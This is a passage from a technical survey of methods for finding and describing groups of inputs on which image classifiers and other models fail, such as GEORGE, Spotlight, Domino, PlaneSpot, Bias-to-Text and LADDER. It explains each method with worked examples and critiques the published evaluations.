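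Plumb and colleagues tested whether the results depend on which property defines the blind spot. They drew images of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares. To create blind spots, they mislabelled every training image that had a certain combination of properties, such as an orange square with stripes on a grey background. Results varied more with the kind of property for the two methods that used outside embeddings than for the two that used the network's own activations. All four did worse when the definition included whether the square was above or below the middle of the image.

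The networks must have detected the position, since they got nearly every image inside the blind spots wrong and nearly every other image right. Position probably had too little effect on the embeddings to shape the groups. Grouping images by their embeddings can therefore miss a difference that the embeddings encode, because colour or texture has a much larger effect on the distances between images.

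The networks' own activations may also have done comparatively well because of how Plumb and colleagues created the blind spots. A network has to detect stripes and orange to reproduce wrong labels on striped orange squares, but it has no such reason to detect a subgroup it saw only a few times. The kind of image also matters. Domino overtook one of the methods that had beaten it on drawn shapes when both were tested on real photographs, and further tests showed that part of the change was due to CLIP. Plumb and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's training images are more like photographs than like drawings.

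### Influence embeddings

Two photographs can look different and still go wrong for the same reason. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore compare inputs by the training examples that drive their predictions. The influence of a training example on a test input is the change in the model's loss on that input if developers removed the example and trained again. An existing formula estimates this without retraining:

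influence(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z′ is the training example and z is the test input. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss on an input changes with each of the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Each test input has a list of influences, one for each training example. These lists are too long to cluster, so Wang and colleagues compress each one into an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers. Inputs with similar embeddings have similar lists of influences.

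A simplified version that uses only the network's last layer shows what makes two inputs alike:

similarity = [(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

Here x is an input's activations, y is its true label written as zeros and a one, and p is the predicted probabilities. The dots mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the classifier calls two white dogs "cat", at 0.97 and 0.95 confidence. With the entries ordered dog, then cat, y − p is (0.97, −0.97) for the first dog and (0.95, −0.95) for the second, so the first bracket for the pair is 1.84. For a white cat that the classifier correctly labels at 0.97, y − p is (−0.03, 0.03). The first bracket for this cat and the first dog is −0.06, so the cat is separated from the dogs even if all three have identical activations.

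On the trained models that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, this method usually beat Domino. For photographs, its precision-at-10 was 0.65 on rare slices, compared with 0.40 for Domino, and 0.55 on correlations, compared with 0.45. Part of the gain may come from the grouping algorithm, which also differed.

Wang and colleagues' examples show more clearly what influence adds. In one group of errors by an ImageNet classifier, most of the images were vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training examples that most harmed these predictions all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. An embedding of general appearance would be unlikely to group snakes with clocks.

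In another experiment, they added an artificial mark to all the training X-rays of one age group and left the test X-rays unmarked. The model failed on test X-rays from that age group. About 80% of the training examples that contributed most to these failures had the mark. The appearance of the test X-rays alone could not have revealed the mark, because they didn't have it.

Computing influence requires the training data and the model's weights, so it does not work on a black box. Someone must also look at the harmful training examples and work out what they have in common.

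### Concept scores

A concept bottleneck model scores a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. *CB-SLICE* uses the scores as features. For each class, it selects the concepts whose scores would change the prediction most if altered, then groups the errors by their scores on those concepts.

One test used a dataset in which land birds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. The model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. In one group of errors, the land birds were in front of a lake and the model had wrongly scored them as medium-sized. Nearly all medium-sized birds with a lake behind them in the data were waterbirds. In another test, the model had to add two handwritten digits. The method found that the model kept reading a 3 on the right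 as a 2, a failure the researchers had not planted.

Across four datasets and two ways of training the model, precision-at-10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. These scores overstate the method's performance because some of the concept lists already contained the cause of the planted errors. The researchers had added the background to the list for birds and the colour red to the list for digits. Like Slice Finder, the method can find new combinations of listed properties, and it can also show that the model misread one of those properties, but it cannot supply a concept that is missing from the list.

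### The record of which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compares inputs mainly by which models fail on them, rather than by what they contain. The study collected the results of 18 language models on 2,664 benchmark tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. It kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. Each task has 18 results, a pass or fail for each model, and two tasks are alike if the same models fail both.

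Saban combined this list with an embedding of the task's text, weighting the results 0.9 and the text 0.1, and obtained 25 clusters. About 87% of the clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark. Some contained both general knowledge questions and coding problems, which a reader would be unlikely to group from their text alone.

The clusters were loose, with a silhouette of only 0.119. Silhouette ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. To test whether the clustering was due to chance, Saban kept each task's cluster fixed and shuffled every model's results across the tasks. This preserves each model's pass rate but removes the pattern of which models fail together. A repeat run on the real data gave a silhouette of 0.140. None of 1,000 shuffles reached that value, and their average was −0.085.

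This test is weaker than it looks. The algorithm had fitted the clusters to the real results, so they were bound to suit shuffled results less well. A fairer test would form new clusters after every shuffle, which Saban avoided because of the computation required. Also, 55.2% of the results were missing, mostly because twelve of the models had no results for three of the six benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average, so all tasks from those three benchmarks have the same value for any one of the twelve models. This makes the tasks look alike for a reason unrelated to their difficulty, and shuffling destroys that similarity along with any real pattern.

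A test on held-out models is more convincing. Saban rebuilt the clusters without one model and used a small sample of tasks to rank that model's weaknesses. With 50 tasks chosen to cover the clusters, the ranking's correlation with the true one was 0.81, against 0.34 for random tasks and 0.64 for tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the benchmarks worked as well as choosing them to cover the clusters.

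The record of which models failed each task cannot separate the tasks that every model failed, because their lists of failing models are identical. Saban classed 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures. Among these, only the text, which has a small weight in the comparison, can distinguish a misleading question from a difficult proof.

### What the features leave out

The features limit grouping just as they limit the search, because examples cannot be grouped by a difference that the features do not encode. Suppose 40 misclassified white dogs and 360 correctly classified black dogs have identical feature values. Any grouping based on those features must keep all 400 together, with an error rate of 10%. Adding the true label and the prediction to the features would separate the 40 errors, but only as "dogs that the model called cats", which is the kind of trivial group that the coherence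 requirement rules out.

The best features depend on the suspected cause of the failures and on what the investigator can access. The classifier's own activations are a reasonable choice for finding a misleading correlation. An embedding from an outside model is better for finding a rare subgroup, if that model was trained on data similar to the inputs. A company that cannot see inside its classifier can use only recorded attributes, outside embeddings and comparisons with other models, unless it trains its own concept bottleneck model.

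Embeddings from an outside model can encode a factor that no one has listed, but their training data also limits them. Eyuboglu and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether embeddings trained on images and text from the web make failures on underrepresented groups harder to find.

An engineer who suspects a particular factor can check whether the features capture it before grouping any failures, by training a simple classifier to predict the factor from the features of a few hundred labelled photographs. If the classifier does no better than chance, groups built on those features are unlikely to reveal the factor. This check is impossible for a factor that nobody has thought of. The best precaution against missing such a factor is to group the same failures several times with different kinds of features, since a difference that is hard to detect in one embedding may be obvious in another.

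## Grouping failures by clustering

Once every photograph has an embedding, a true label and a prediction, a program can look for error slices by clustering, which means sorting points into groups of near neighbours. Ordinary clustering does not take errors into account, so if the white dogs lie among the other dogs in the embedding, they may end up in a group of 500 dogs, most of which the classifier labels correctly. Selecting the forty photographs with the highest loss finds the worst errors, but those photographs may have nothing in common. The main methods differ in how they combine error with similarity.

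### Clustering within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presented GEORGE, which forms clusters first and looks at the errors afterwards. GEORGE relies on the fact that a network's prediction depends only on its final activations. If white dogs and black dogs had the same distribution of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both, so a network that does much worse on white dogs must give them different activations. The larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the two groups are to separate.

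The method has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on the broad labels, such as "dog" and "cat", and record the activations for each image.
2. Compress the activations to a few numbers with UMAP, a program that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Cluster the dogs and the cats separately, and choose the number of clusters that gives the best silhouette.
4. Split the clusters further to find small groups inside them, and discard the splits that look spurious.
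5. Compute the accuracy in each cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues added the fourth step because standard clustering programs often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. These were often the rare subclasses on which the network did badly.

The best example of GEORGE's clustering is a 2020 model that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, with an overall AUC of 0.957. GEORGE separated the benign lesions with a brightly coloured patch in the picture from those without one. In 70% of runs it also split the patch-free lesions, and in one of the resulting clusters at least 77% of the patients had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUC was 0.922 on images without patches and 0.875 on the biopsy cases. GEORGE had no record of patches or biopsies, and the researchers identified the biopsy group afterwards from the diagnosis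 records.

Other clusters were much less pure. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, a network had to tell blond hair from other hair. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and the network was right on 40.3% of them. One cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of its members, and most of the members were women. This mixing also makes the problem look less severe, since accuracy in the worst cluster was 56.7%.

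GEORGE then trains a new classifier to minimise the loss in the worst cluster. This helped even when the clusters were impure, raising accuracy on blond men to 53.7%. Accuracy reached 87.3% with clusters from BiT embeddings, close to the 89.3% that the same training achieved with the true subgroups.

### Moving a region towards high loss

GEORGE divides up all the data, including the parts where the classifier works well. The method of d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searches only for a region of the embedding with high loss. The region has a centre μ and a precision τ, and each input x gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

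k = max(1 − τ × (distance from x to μ)², 0)

The search adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ k × loss / Σ k, on condition that Σ k ≥ S.

Suppose a spotlight covers two misclassified white dogs and a correctly classified cat. Their weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and their losses are 3.5, 3.0 and 0.1. The weighted average is (3.5 + 2.4 + 0.02) / 2 = 2.96. Covering only the first dog would give 3.5, so without the minimum total weight S, the spotlight would shrink to the one photograph with the highest loss.

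The spotlight first covers the whole dataset. A penalty discourages its total weight from falling below a minimum, which the program gradually lowers towards S over 5,000 steps. To find another region, the program multiplies each input's loss by (1 − k / largest k) and searches again. An input at the centre of the first spotlight then has no loss, and one with weight 0.8 keeps a fifth of its original loss.

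In the 2021 experiments, spotlights on a network that predicted gender from portraits picked out faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Asian people, and black people in poor light. On a sentiment classifier trained on English text, the first spotlight picked out Amazon reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently classified as negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were nearly all mislabelled, such as complaints with a four-star rating. One of GEORGE's clusters also contained many Spanish reviews, but mixed with other positive reviews.

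A spotlight can also cross class boundaries. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, d'Eon and colleagues found weak areas that each span many classes, such as tools and people at work. They could not run GEORGE on ImageNet because 50 test photographs per class were too few to split.

The method needs a spotlight size, S. After trying sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data, d'Eon and colleagues chose 2% for images and 5% for other data. Smaller spotlights contained too few inputs to show a common property, and larger ones included too many unrelated inputs. They judged this by eye or from lists of frequent words, so their experiments are stronger evidence that spotlights find high-loss inputs than that those inputs share a property.

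### Modelling errors and embeddings together

Loss does not distinguish a dog called a cat from a cat called a dog. Eyuboglu and colleagues wanted groups with a single type of error, so Domino models the labels and predictions directly. (Simply adding the loss to the embedding as one more number often fails, they found, probably because the other numbers drown it out.)

Domino is a mixture model, which treats the data as if each input came from one of several groups. Every group j has a share p(j) of the data, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings z, and its own probabilities for the true label y and the prediction ŷ. Fitting the model means finding the values that maximise the log-likelihood

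L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ p(j) × p(zᵢ | j) × p(yᵢ | j)^γ × p(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where i runs over the inputs and j over the groups. The error weight γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding.

The program uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two calculations. The first estimates how strongly each input belongs to each group. Suppose there are two equally sized groups. Group A holds dogs that the classifier usually gets right, and group B holds dogs that it usually calls cats. A dog that the classifier called a cat has an embedding density of 0.5 under A and 0.2 under B, so it looks more like the dogs in A.

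In both groups, 90% of the labels are "dog". The prediction is "cat" for 10% of group A and 80% of group B. The label and prediction therefore contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under A and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under B. The equal shares cancel out, which leaves:

- With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, and the dog belongs to A with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71.
- With γ = 1, the products are 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 and 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144, and the dog belongs to B with probability 0.144 / 0.189 = 0.76.

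The second calculation updates the groups. B's new centre is a weighted average of the embeddings, in which this dog has a weight of 0.76. This moves B slightly towards the dog, so similar errors will be assigned to B more strongly in the next round.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. The probability that the dog belongs to A is then about two in a billion, so appearance has almost no effect on the choice between a mostly correct group and a mostly wrong one. Appearance still determines the choice between two groups with the same type of error. They advise lowering γ if the groups look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does not perform poorly on them.

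Domino fits 25 groups and starts each one with inputs from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that crosses true labels with predictions. With two classes, the matrix has four cells, so each cell gets at least six groups. Starting from an ordinary clustering of the embeddings gave groups that mixed correct and incorrect predictions. Domino then returns the groups whose predictions differ most from their labels. Group B is 90% dogs by label and 20% dogs by prediction, a large difference. A group that was half dogs predicted to be cats and half cats predicted to be dogs would show no difference, although every prediction in it is wrong. Starting from single cells makes such a group less likely.

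In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested several methods on the same CLIP embeddings. On photographs with rare or mislabelled slices, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method. But on slices caused by a misleading correlation, a baseline that only sorted images into the cells of the confusion matrix did better than Domino. A strong correlation can account for most of the errors in a cell, which leaves little for clustering to add. Looking through the cells takes very little effort, so it makes sense to do that first.

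### Clustering on a flat map

Clustering generally gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. Domino reduces long embeddings to 128 numbers, whereas PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, reduces them to two. It works on one class at a time:

1. Take the classifier's activations for all images of the class, such as the dogs.
2. Use a program called scvis to place the images on a two-dimensional map. Biologists developed scvis to pick out cell types, which can also be small groups in data with many dimensions.
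3. Rescale the map so that both coordinates run from 0 to 1, and add a third coordinate, w times the classifier's confidence in the correct class.
4. Fit an ordinary mixture of bell-shaped groups to the three coordinates. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra groups, sets their number.
5. Rank the groups by error rate times number of errors.

In a trial on 50 models with planted blind spots, PlaneSpot recovered an average of 85% of the blind spots with a two-dimensional map and 53% with sixteen dimensions.

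The ranking favours large groups. A group with 20 errors in 40 images scores 0.5 × 20 = 10. A group with 9 errors in 10 images scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and ranks lower, although the classifier fails on nearly all its images. This order suits a developer who wants to remove as many errors as possible. A developer looking for rare but dangerous failures could also sort the groups by error rate, which would put the smaller group first.

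### Rewarding groups of neighbours

GEORGE, Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot all pursue coherence indirectly, by grouping points that lie close together. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, put a measure of coherence into the objective itself. They link each input to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. The compactness of a group S is

compactness(S) = (number of links from members of S to other members) / (number of members)

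This is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the group, so it runs from 0 to 10.

The idea is that high-dimensional data tend to lie on a curved surface, called a manifold. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, and a chain of nearest neighbours follows the surface. Variance, which uses straight-line distance, gave odd results on the celebrity portraits, where blond men had a higher variance than all blond people. But compactness rose every time the researchers narrowed a group by hair colour or sex.

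To find an error slice, the method gives each input a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ × wⱼ × qᵢⱼ, on condition that Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

Here qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's ten nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, n is the number of inputs, α caps the size of the slice, and λ sets how much coherence counts. With λ = 1, adding an isolated photograph with a loss of 5 raises the total by 5, while adding a photograph of a white dog with a loss of 3 raises it by 9 if three selected dogs are among its nearest neighbours and it is also among theirs. Since every input has exactly ten links, rewarding links inside the group also penalises links that leave it. General optimisation software solves the problem, and the inputs with the highest weights form the slice. The user can then remove them and run the method again to find another slice.

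Yu and colleagues tested the method on 886 trained models that Eyuboglu and colleagues had published. Its precision-at-10 was higher than Domino's on correlations (0.47 versus 0.36), rare slices (0.61 versus 0.53) and mislabelled slices (0.61 versus 0.52). It also scored highest on compactness, but this is weaker evidence because the method optimises compactness. It was slower than Domino, taking 171 seconds rather than 26 on 16,811 portraits.

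On the celebrity portraits, one run returned blond men. Another, restricted to people without blond hair, returned women in photographs with a vintage, twentieth-century look. The classifier was right on 75.7% of that group, compared with 98.2% of non-blond people overall. Vintage style is not among the 40 attributes that the dataset records for each portrait. The method needs only a loss for each input, so Yu and colleagues could also apply it to a program that locates pedestrians in street scenes, where it returned pictures taken at night.

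Published comparisons rank the methods differently. PlaneSpot recovered the most planted blind spots in Plumb and colleagues' tests but came last of four methods in Yu and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues ran it on CLIP embeddings, although its designers built it around the classifier's own activations. Yu and colleagues also looked for one slice per model, while Plumb and colleagues planted up to three. Each team found its own method best, so users have good reason to try more than one.

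### How groupings go wrong

**Merged groups.** Plumb and colleagues traced the images in the blind spots that each method missed. Groups that combined several blind spots contained 57% of these images for PlaneSpot, 36% for Domino and 33% for Spotlight. A merged group has a high error rate, but no single description fits it. For example, half of its members might be white dogs and the other half black dogs in knitted coats.

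The embedding usually did not cause the mergers. Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps for the ten models on which PlaneSpot had merged the most, and in eight of them the blind spots were easy to tell apart by eye. Someone who suspects a merger can therefore look at the map or cluster the group again on its own. A program can also split one blind spot into several groups, such as white dogs indoors and white dogs outdoors. This is less harmful because a person can notice the overlapping descriptions and combine the groups.

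**Diluted groups.** A group can also contain too many inputs from outside any blind spot, as GEORGE's cluster of blond men did. Its error rate is then only somewhat above average, and the model predicts its typical member correctly. Dilution accounted for 42% of the images in the blind spots that PlaneSpot missed, compared with 24% for Domino and 4% for Spotlight.

Methods that use a model's errors to form groups can overstate how often the model fails on a given kind of input. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returns only the 10% that the classifier got wrong, the classifier appears to fail on all such photographs. The error rate inside a discovered group is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on new inputs of the same kind.

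Clustering methods can miss small blind spots. Spotlight sets a minimum group size, standard clustering tends to absorb small clusters into large ones, and PlaneSpot ranks small groups lower. In Plumb and colleagues' tests, Domino and PlaneSpot recovered fewer of the blind spots that combined more properties and so covered fewer images. When Plumb and colleagues looked at maps of large public datasets, several known blind spots appeared as small clusters or odd shapes that a standard clustering program would be unlikely to return.

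This is the hardest problem to notice, because the only sign of a missing group is among the errors that the returned groups leave out. If the returned groups account for 60 of 200 errors, the other 140 are either scattered or belong to groups that the method lost, and clustering those errors separately may reveal some of the lost groups.

The groups can depend heavily on a setting the user has to choose. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 models with planted blind spots. The table shows the average share of blind spots each method recovered.

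| Method and setting | Values tried | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight, minimum size as a share of the data | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 49%, 88%, 88%, 48% |
| Domino, error weight γ | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 48%, 72%, 70%, 60% |
| PlaneSpot, confidence weight w | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 57%, 95%, 88%, 87% |

Doubling Spotlight's minimum size from 0.02 to 0.04 cut its success by almost half. The researchers could pick the best values because they had planted the blind spots, but a user with a real model doesn't know its blind spots in advance. The best value also varies between blind spots. Minimum sizes of 0.01 and 0.02 worked equally well on average, but they differed considerably in how well they found blind spots of different specificity. A model with both large and small blind spots may therefore need several runs with different minimum sizes.

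Yu and colleagues offer a partial solution for choosing λ. They find a slice in one half of the labelled data and measure it in the other half. They keep the value of λ that gives the highest compactness, as long as accuracy in the slice is at least 15 points below overall accuracy. This doesn't require knowing the true slices. They still set the size cap α from experience, and it strongly affects which slice is found. For blond people, accuracy in the discovered slice was 19.2% with a cap of 1% of the data and 67.7% with a cap of 30%, compared with 76.4% for blond people overall.

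A group that appears under several clustering settings is less likely to be an artifact of any one setting. It is still only a candidate blind spot, because the largest error gap among many groups can arise by chance (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026, *Measurement Under Selection*).

### Asking a person who belongs

A person can often see at once that two failures are of different kinds, even when an algorithm has grouped them together. Zhang and colleagues use this ability in a method they call active slice discovery. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly said that Montreal is further north than London. The program might next pick another question that GPT-5 got wrong, about whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. An annotator confirms that both errors are of the same kind, perhaps a tendency to treat cold places as northern. The program adds the annotator's judgment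 to its examples and chooses the next question.

The program learns a membership classifier, which predicts whether an input belongs to the slice. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 on a dataset of online comments, using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, as features. They used the dataset's existing labels to simulate the annotator. The slices included comments about women or Christians and comments that readers had marked "disagree" or "sad".

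On several slices, using 2 to 10% of the membership labels came close to the accuracy reached with all of them. The best strategy was to ask about the comments on which the membership classifier was least certain, which took fewer labels than choosing comments at random or choosing a varied set.

The number of labels needed depended heavily on the kind of slice. A few hundred were enough for comments about women or Christians, which often share particular words. A simple membership classifier hardly improved results on the "disagree" and "sad" slices with fewer than 1,000 labels, probably because readers disagree with comments on every subject. A neural network did better on "disagree" with far fewer labels, but it required careful tuning.

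High accuracy can be misleading for a rare slice. If one comment in ten belongs to the slice, a classifier that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time but finds none of the comments in it. The slices in this test were also categories the dataset already recorded, so the annotator's answers were never in doubt.

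## Describing a failure group in words

An engineer needs a description of a group of misclassified photographs, such as "white dogs", to collect more training photographs like them, add a test or restrict the classifier's use. The shared property can be hard to spot by eye, so several methods generate descriptions automatically. These methods differ mainly in where their words come from, which also limits the properties they can describe.

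### Ranking a list of phrases

CLIP places images and text in one space, so a program can compare a group of photographs with a phrase directly. Eyuboglu and colleagues used this to add a naming step to Domino. Each phrase in a prepared list gets the score

t · (group average − class average)

where t is the phrase's embedding. The group average is the mean embedding of the images, weighted by how strongly each belongs to the group, and the class average is the mean for the most common class in the group. Domino returns the phrase with the highest score.

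Suppose the embedding had only three numbers, for "dog", "white" and "grass". The misclassified group averages (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and all dogs average (0.9, 0.1, 0.3). If the program used the group average alone, "dog" would score highest, at 0.9 against 0.6 for "white", but that word doesn't distinguish the group from other dogs. The difference between the averages is (0, 0.5, 0), so "white" scores 0.5 and the other two words score 0.

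In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the descriptions on natural photographs with known error slices, counting a synonym as correct.

| Cause of the error slice | Right name came first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Misleading correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The list held thousands of phrases, so these results are far better than chance. Still, the right name was missing from the top ten in 43 to 51% of the tests, and someone with a real model would not know which of the ten was right. The figures also combine grouping errors with ranking errors, because a badly formed group will get a wrong name however good the ranking is.

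The researchers had to build a separate list of candidate descriptions for each kind of data. For ImageNet, they put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of [word]". For celebrity portraits, they wrote thirty templates, had a language model fill in the blanks, and kept the 10,000 most natural phrases. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, they used text from doctors' reports. When a seizure detector did badly on young patients, for example, Domino returned report fragments that mentioned young age.

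Domino always returns a phrase from its list, even if the right one is missing. A one-word template cannot express "white dog on a sofa", though "white" and "sofa" might both rank highly. Some phrases are plainly nonsense, so readers can at least tell that something has gone wrong. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites an example from an earlier study, "a photo of setup by banana".

### Captioning a direction

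A phrase close to a group's average may reflect an accident of who is in the group. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, instead look for words that describe the difference between failures and successes. For each class, they take held-out images and train a linear classifier on the CLIP embeddings to separate those the model got right from those it got wrong. This gives every embedding x a value

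h(x) = w · x + b

which is positive on the correct side of the boundary and negative on the error side. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the direction from hard images to easy ones.

To caption the direction, the program starts from a reference caption r, such as "a photo of a cat", and a list of more detailed captions c, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". For each c, it computes h for the normalized difference (c − r) / ‖c − r‖, which isolates what the extra words add, and it returns the caption with the most negative value. The linear classifier's accuracy on new images shows whether there is a consistent pattern to describe. In tests with a planted correlation, that accuracy rose with the correlation's strength.

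They checked the captions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. In each broad class they removed 75% of one subclass from the training data, for instance the beavers among the aquatic mammals. The program ranked the reduced subclass's caption first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%. It had only five captions to choose from, so guessing would have scored 20% and 40%, and the results are not directly comparable with Domino's much lower figures.

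Jain and colleagues compared the two methods on portraits. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using data with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. The network classified 90% of old men correctly, but only 54% of old women. Domino described one group as "her debut album", "carole lombard" and "tina turner", and another as "a compelling man", "a satisfied man" and "a hungry man". A reader could work out that sex matters, but the names and adjectives distract from it.

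The captions from the failure direction read better but were more misleading. For errors on old faces, the top three all began "a photo of a young woman", although every face in that class had the label "old". The misclassified women probably looked younger than the rest of the class, so both "young" and "woman" point towards the errors. An engineer who took these captions literally would collect photographs of young women, a group the network already classified correctly 92% of the time.

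The caption lists were narrow too. For cats in CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, the 99 captions combined an optional colour, from a list of eight, with an optional place or background, from a list of ten. The method identified white cats on grass as hard. If the model had instead struggled with kittens or cats seen from behind, the method would still have returned a colour or a place. The list for portraits came from attributes the dataset already records, so it included no phrase for the vintage look that Yu and colleagues later found among non-blond women.

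### Extracting keywords from captions

A captioning model, which writes a sentence about each image, removes the need for a prepared list. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called Bias-to-Text. It captions every misclassified image of a class and extracts up to 20 common keywords from the captions. Each keyword then gets the score

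average similarity to misclassified images − average similarity to correctly classified images

where similarity comes from CLIP. The subtraction removes words that fit the whole class. On the bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear on water, "bird" scored −0.09 for the waterbirds and "bamboo forest" scored 3.61, because the model failed on waterbirds with land behind them.

The method also produced keywords that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, "flower" marked photographs of ants that the classifier took for bees. In photographs of household objects from around the world, "cave" marked misclassified wardrobes, and "fire" marked misclassified stoves. Among images labelled "fly", the keyword "bee" revealed that some labels were wrong.

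Some of these words describe what an image resembles rather than what it contains. The wardrobes were in dark rooms in low-income countries, not in caves. One keyword for an existing set of photographs with artificial frost was "window", because the frosted images look like scenes behind icy glass. An engineer who read only the keyword might test the classifier on photographs taken through clean windows and find nothing wrong.

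Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and accuracy on images similar to the keyword, as evidence that the score measures real weaknesses. But both quantities rely on similarities computed by CLIP, so part of the correlation comes from using the same model twice. If CLIP confuses frost with windows, for example, the error will affect both the score and the choice of images used to measure accuracy.

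The vocabulary is limited to the words in the captioning model's output. All five captioning models tested led to "man" for misclassified blond people and "forest" for misclassified waterbirds. The words for finer details varied more. For land birds, the default model missed "ocean" and "boat", which three of the others found, and only the default model found "lake". Combining several captioning models gives a wider vocabulary, but some words may be missing from all of them. Kim and colleagues warn that models trained on web images may write uninformative captions for medical or satellite images.

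Captions also seldom mention what is absent. The collapsed-lung classifier fails on patients without a chest drain, and a caption of such an X-ray is unlikely to include the words "no drain". Keywords taken from the captions of the failures would therefore tend to miss the absent drain.

### Asking a language model for hypotheses

One way around this is to describe what the successes have and the failures lack. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, do this and then ask a language model to interpret the result. For one class, such as X-rays with a collapsed lung, the method works as follows:

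1. Take the classifier's activations for each image and convert them, with a linear formula fitted on the training images, to the embedding space of a CLIP-style model.
2. Subtract the average for the misclassified images from the average for the correctly classified ones.
3. Retrieve the sentences whose embeddings best match this difference, 100 for medical images and 200 for ordinary photographs. The sentences come from radiology reports or automatic captions, and the reports need not belong to the images under study.
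4. Give the sentences to a language model and ask which attributes the classifier may depend on. For each one, the model also writes five test sentences that describe the attribute.
5. Average the embeddings of the five test sentences and score every image by its similarity to the average. Images below a threshold count as lacking the attribute.
6. Keep the hypothesis if the error rate among those images exceeds the rate for the whole class by at least 10%.

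The prompt names the task but leaves out the dataset and words such as "tube", "water" and "background", which might give away the answer.

The main experiments used GPT-4o, released in 2024, as the language model. For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences repeatedly mentioned chest tubes, another name for chest drains, and GPT-4o proposed them as a hypothesis. The classifier was right on about 98% of the images that scored as having a tube and 31% of those that scored as lacking one. For waterbirds, the classifier was right on 97.3% of the images that scored as showing a bird in flight and 68.6% of the others. Flight may be a separate weakness, or it may be a proxy for the sea or sky behind the bird. On medical images, LADDER's precision-at-10 was about 50% higher than that of the comparison methods, including Domino. The language model cost about $28 in total.

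The test in steps 5 and 6 is less independent than it looks because it scores images by the classifier's own activations, and the method chose sentences that matched the difference in activations between correctly and incorrectly classified images. Images with low scores will therefore tend to be misclassified even if some of them do show a tube. In another table, Ghosh and colleagues report 60.3% accuracy on patients without tubes for the same type of classifier. That figure and the 31% may come from different images, but the difference suggests that the similarity score exaggerates the accuracy gap between patients with and without tubes.

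LADDER can also work from records instead of sentences, so the test can use the true values. Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the records of patients whose breast cancer a classifier had correctly detected. One resulting hypothesis was that accuracy varied with age, and it was 19.5 points higher for patients over 70 than for the rest. Another was that accuracy varied with a technical field in the image file that sets whether low pixel values mean black or white, and the gap was 10 points. Every file already contained this field, but an engineer could easily overlook it when choosing which groups to compare.

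LADDER can name a property only if it appears in the text and the language model identifies it as a plausible cause. Radiologists write about tubes and fluid but have little reason to mention a small printed mark in the corner of an image. A language model with medical knowledge will identify a chest tube as a likely shortcut, but it may miss an odd detail with no obvious connection to the disease. Replacing the reports with automatically written descriptions worked about as well for ordinary photographs but worse for chest X-rays. Stronger language models have appeared since, but they would still depend on what the text contains.

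*CB-SLICE* (2026) argues more generally that explanations from auxiliary language models can mislead because they are disconnected from the model under test and only approximate the cause of its errors. CB-SLICE instead takes its words from the concept scores that the model itself uses. For each group of errors, it alters one concept score at a time and measures how much this changes the probability that an image belongs to the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the description. This ties the words to the model's own computation but limits them to a vocabulary fixed before training.

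### Describing first and grouping afterwards

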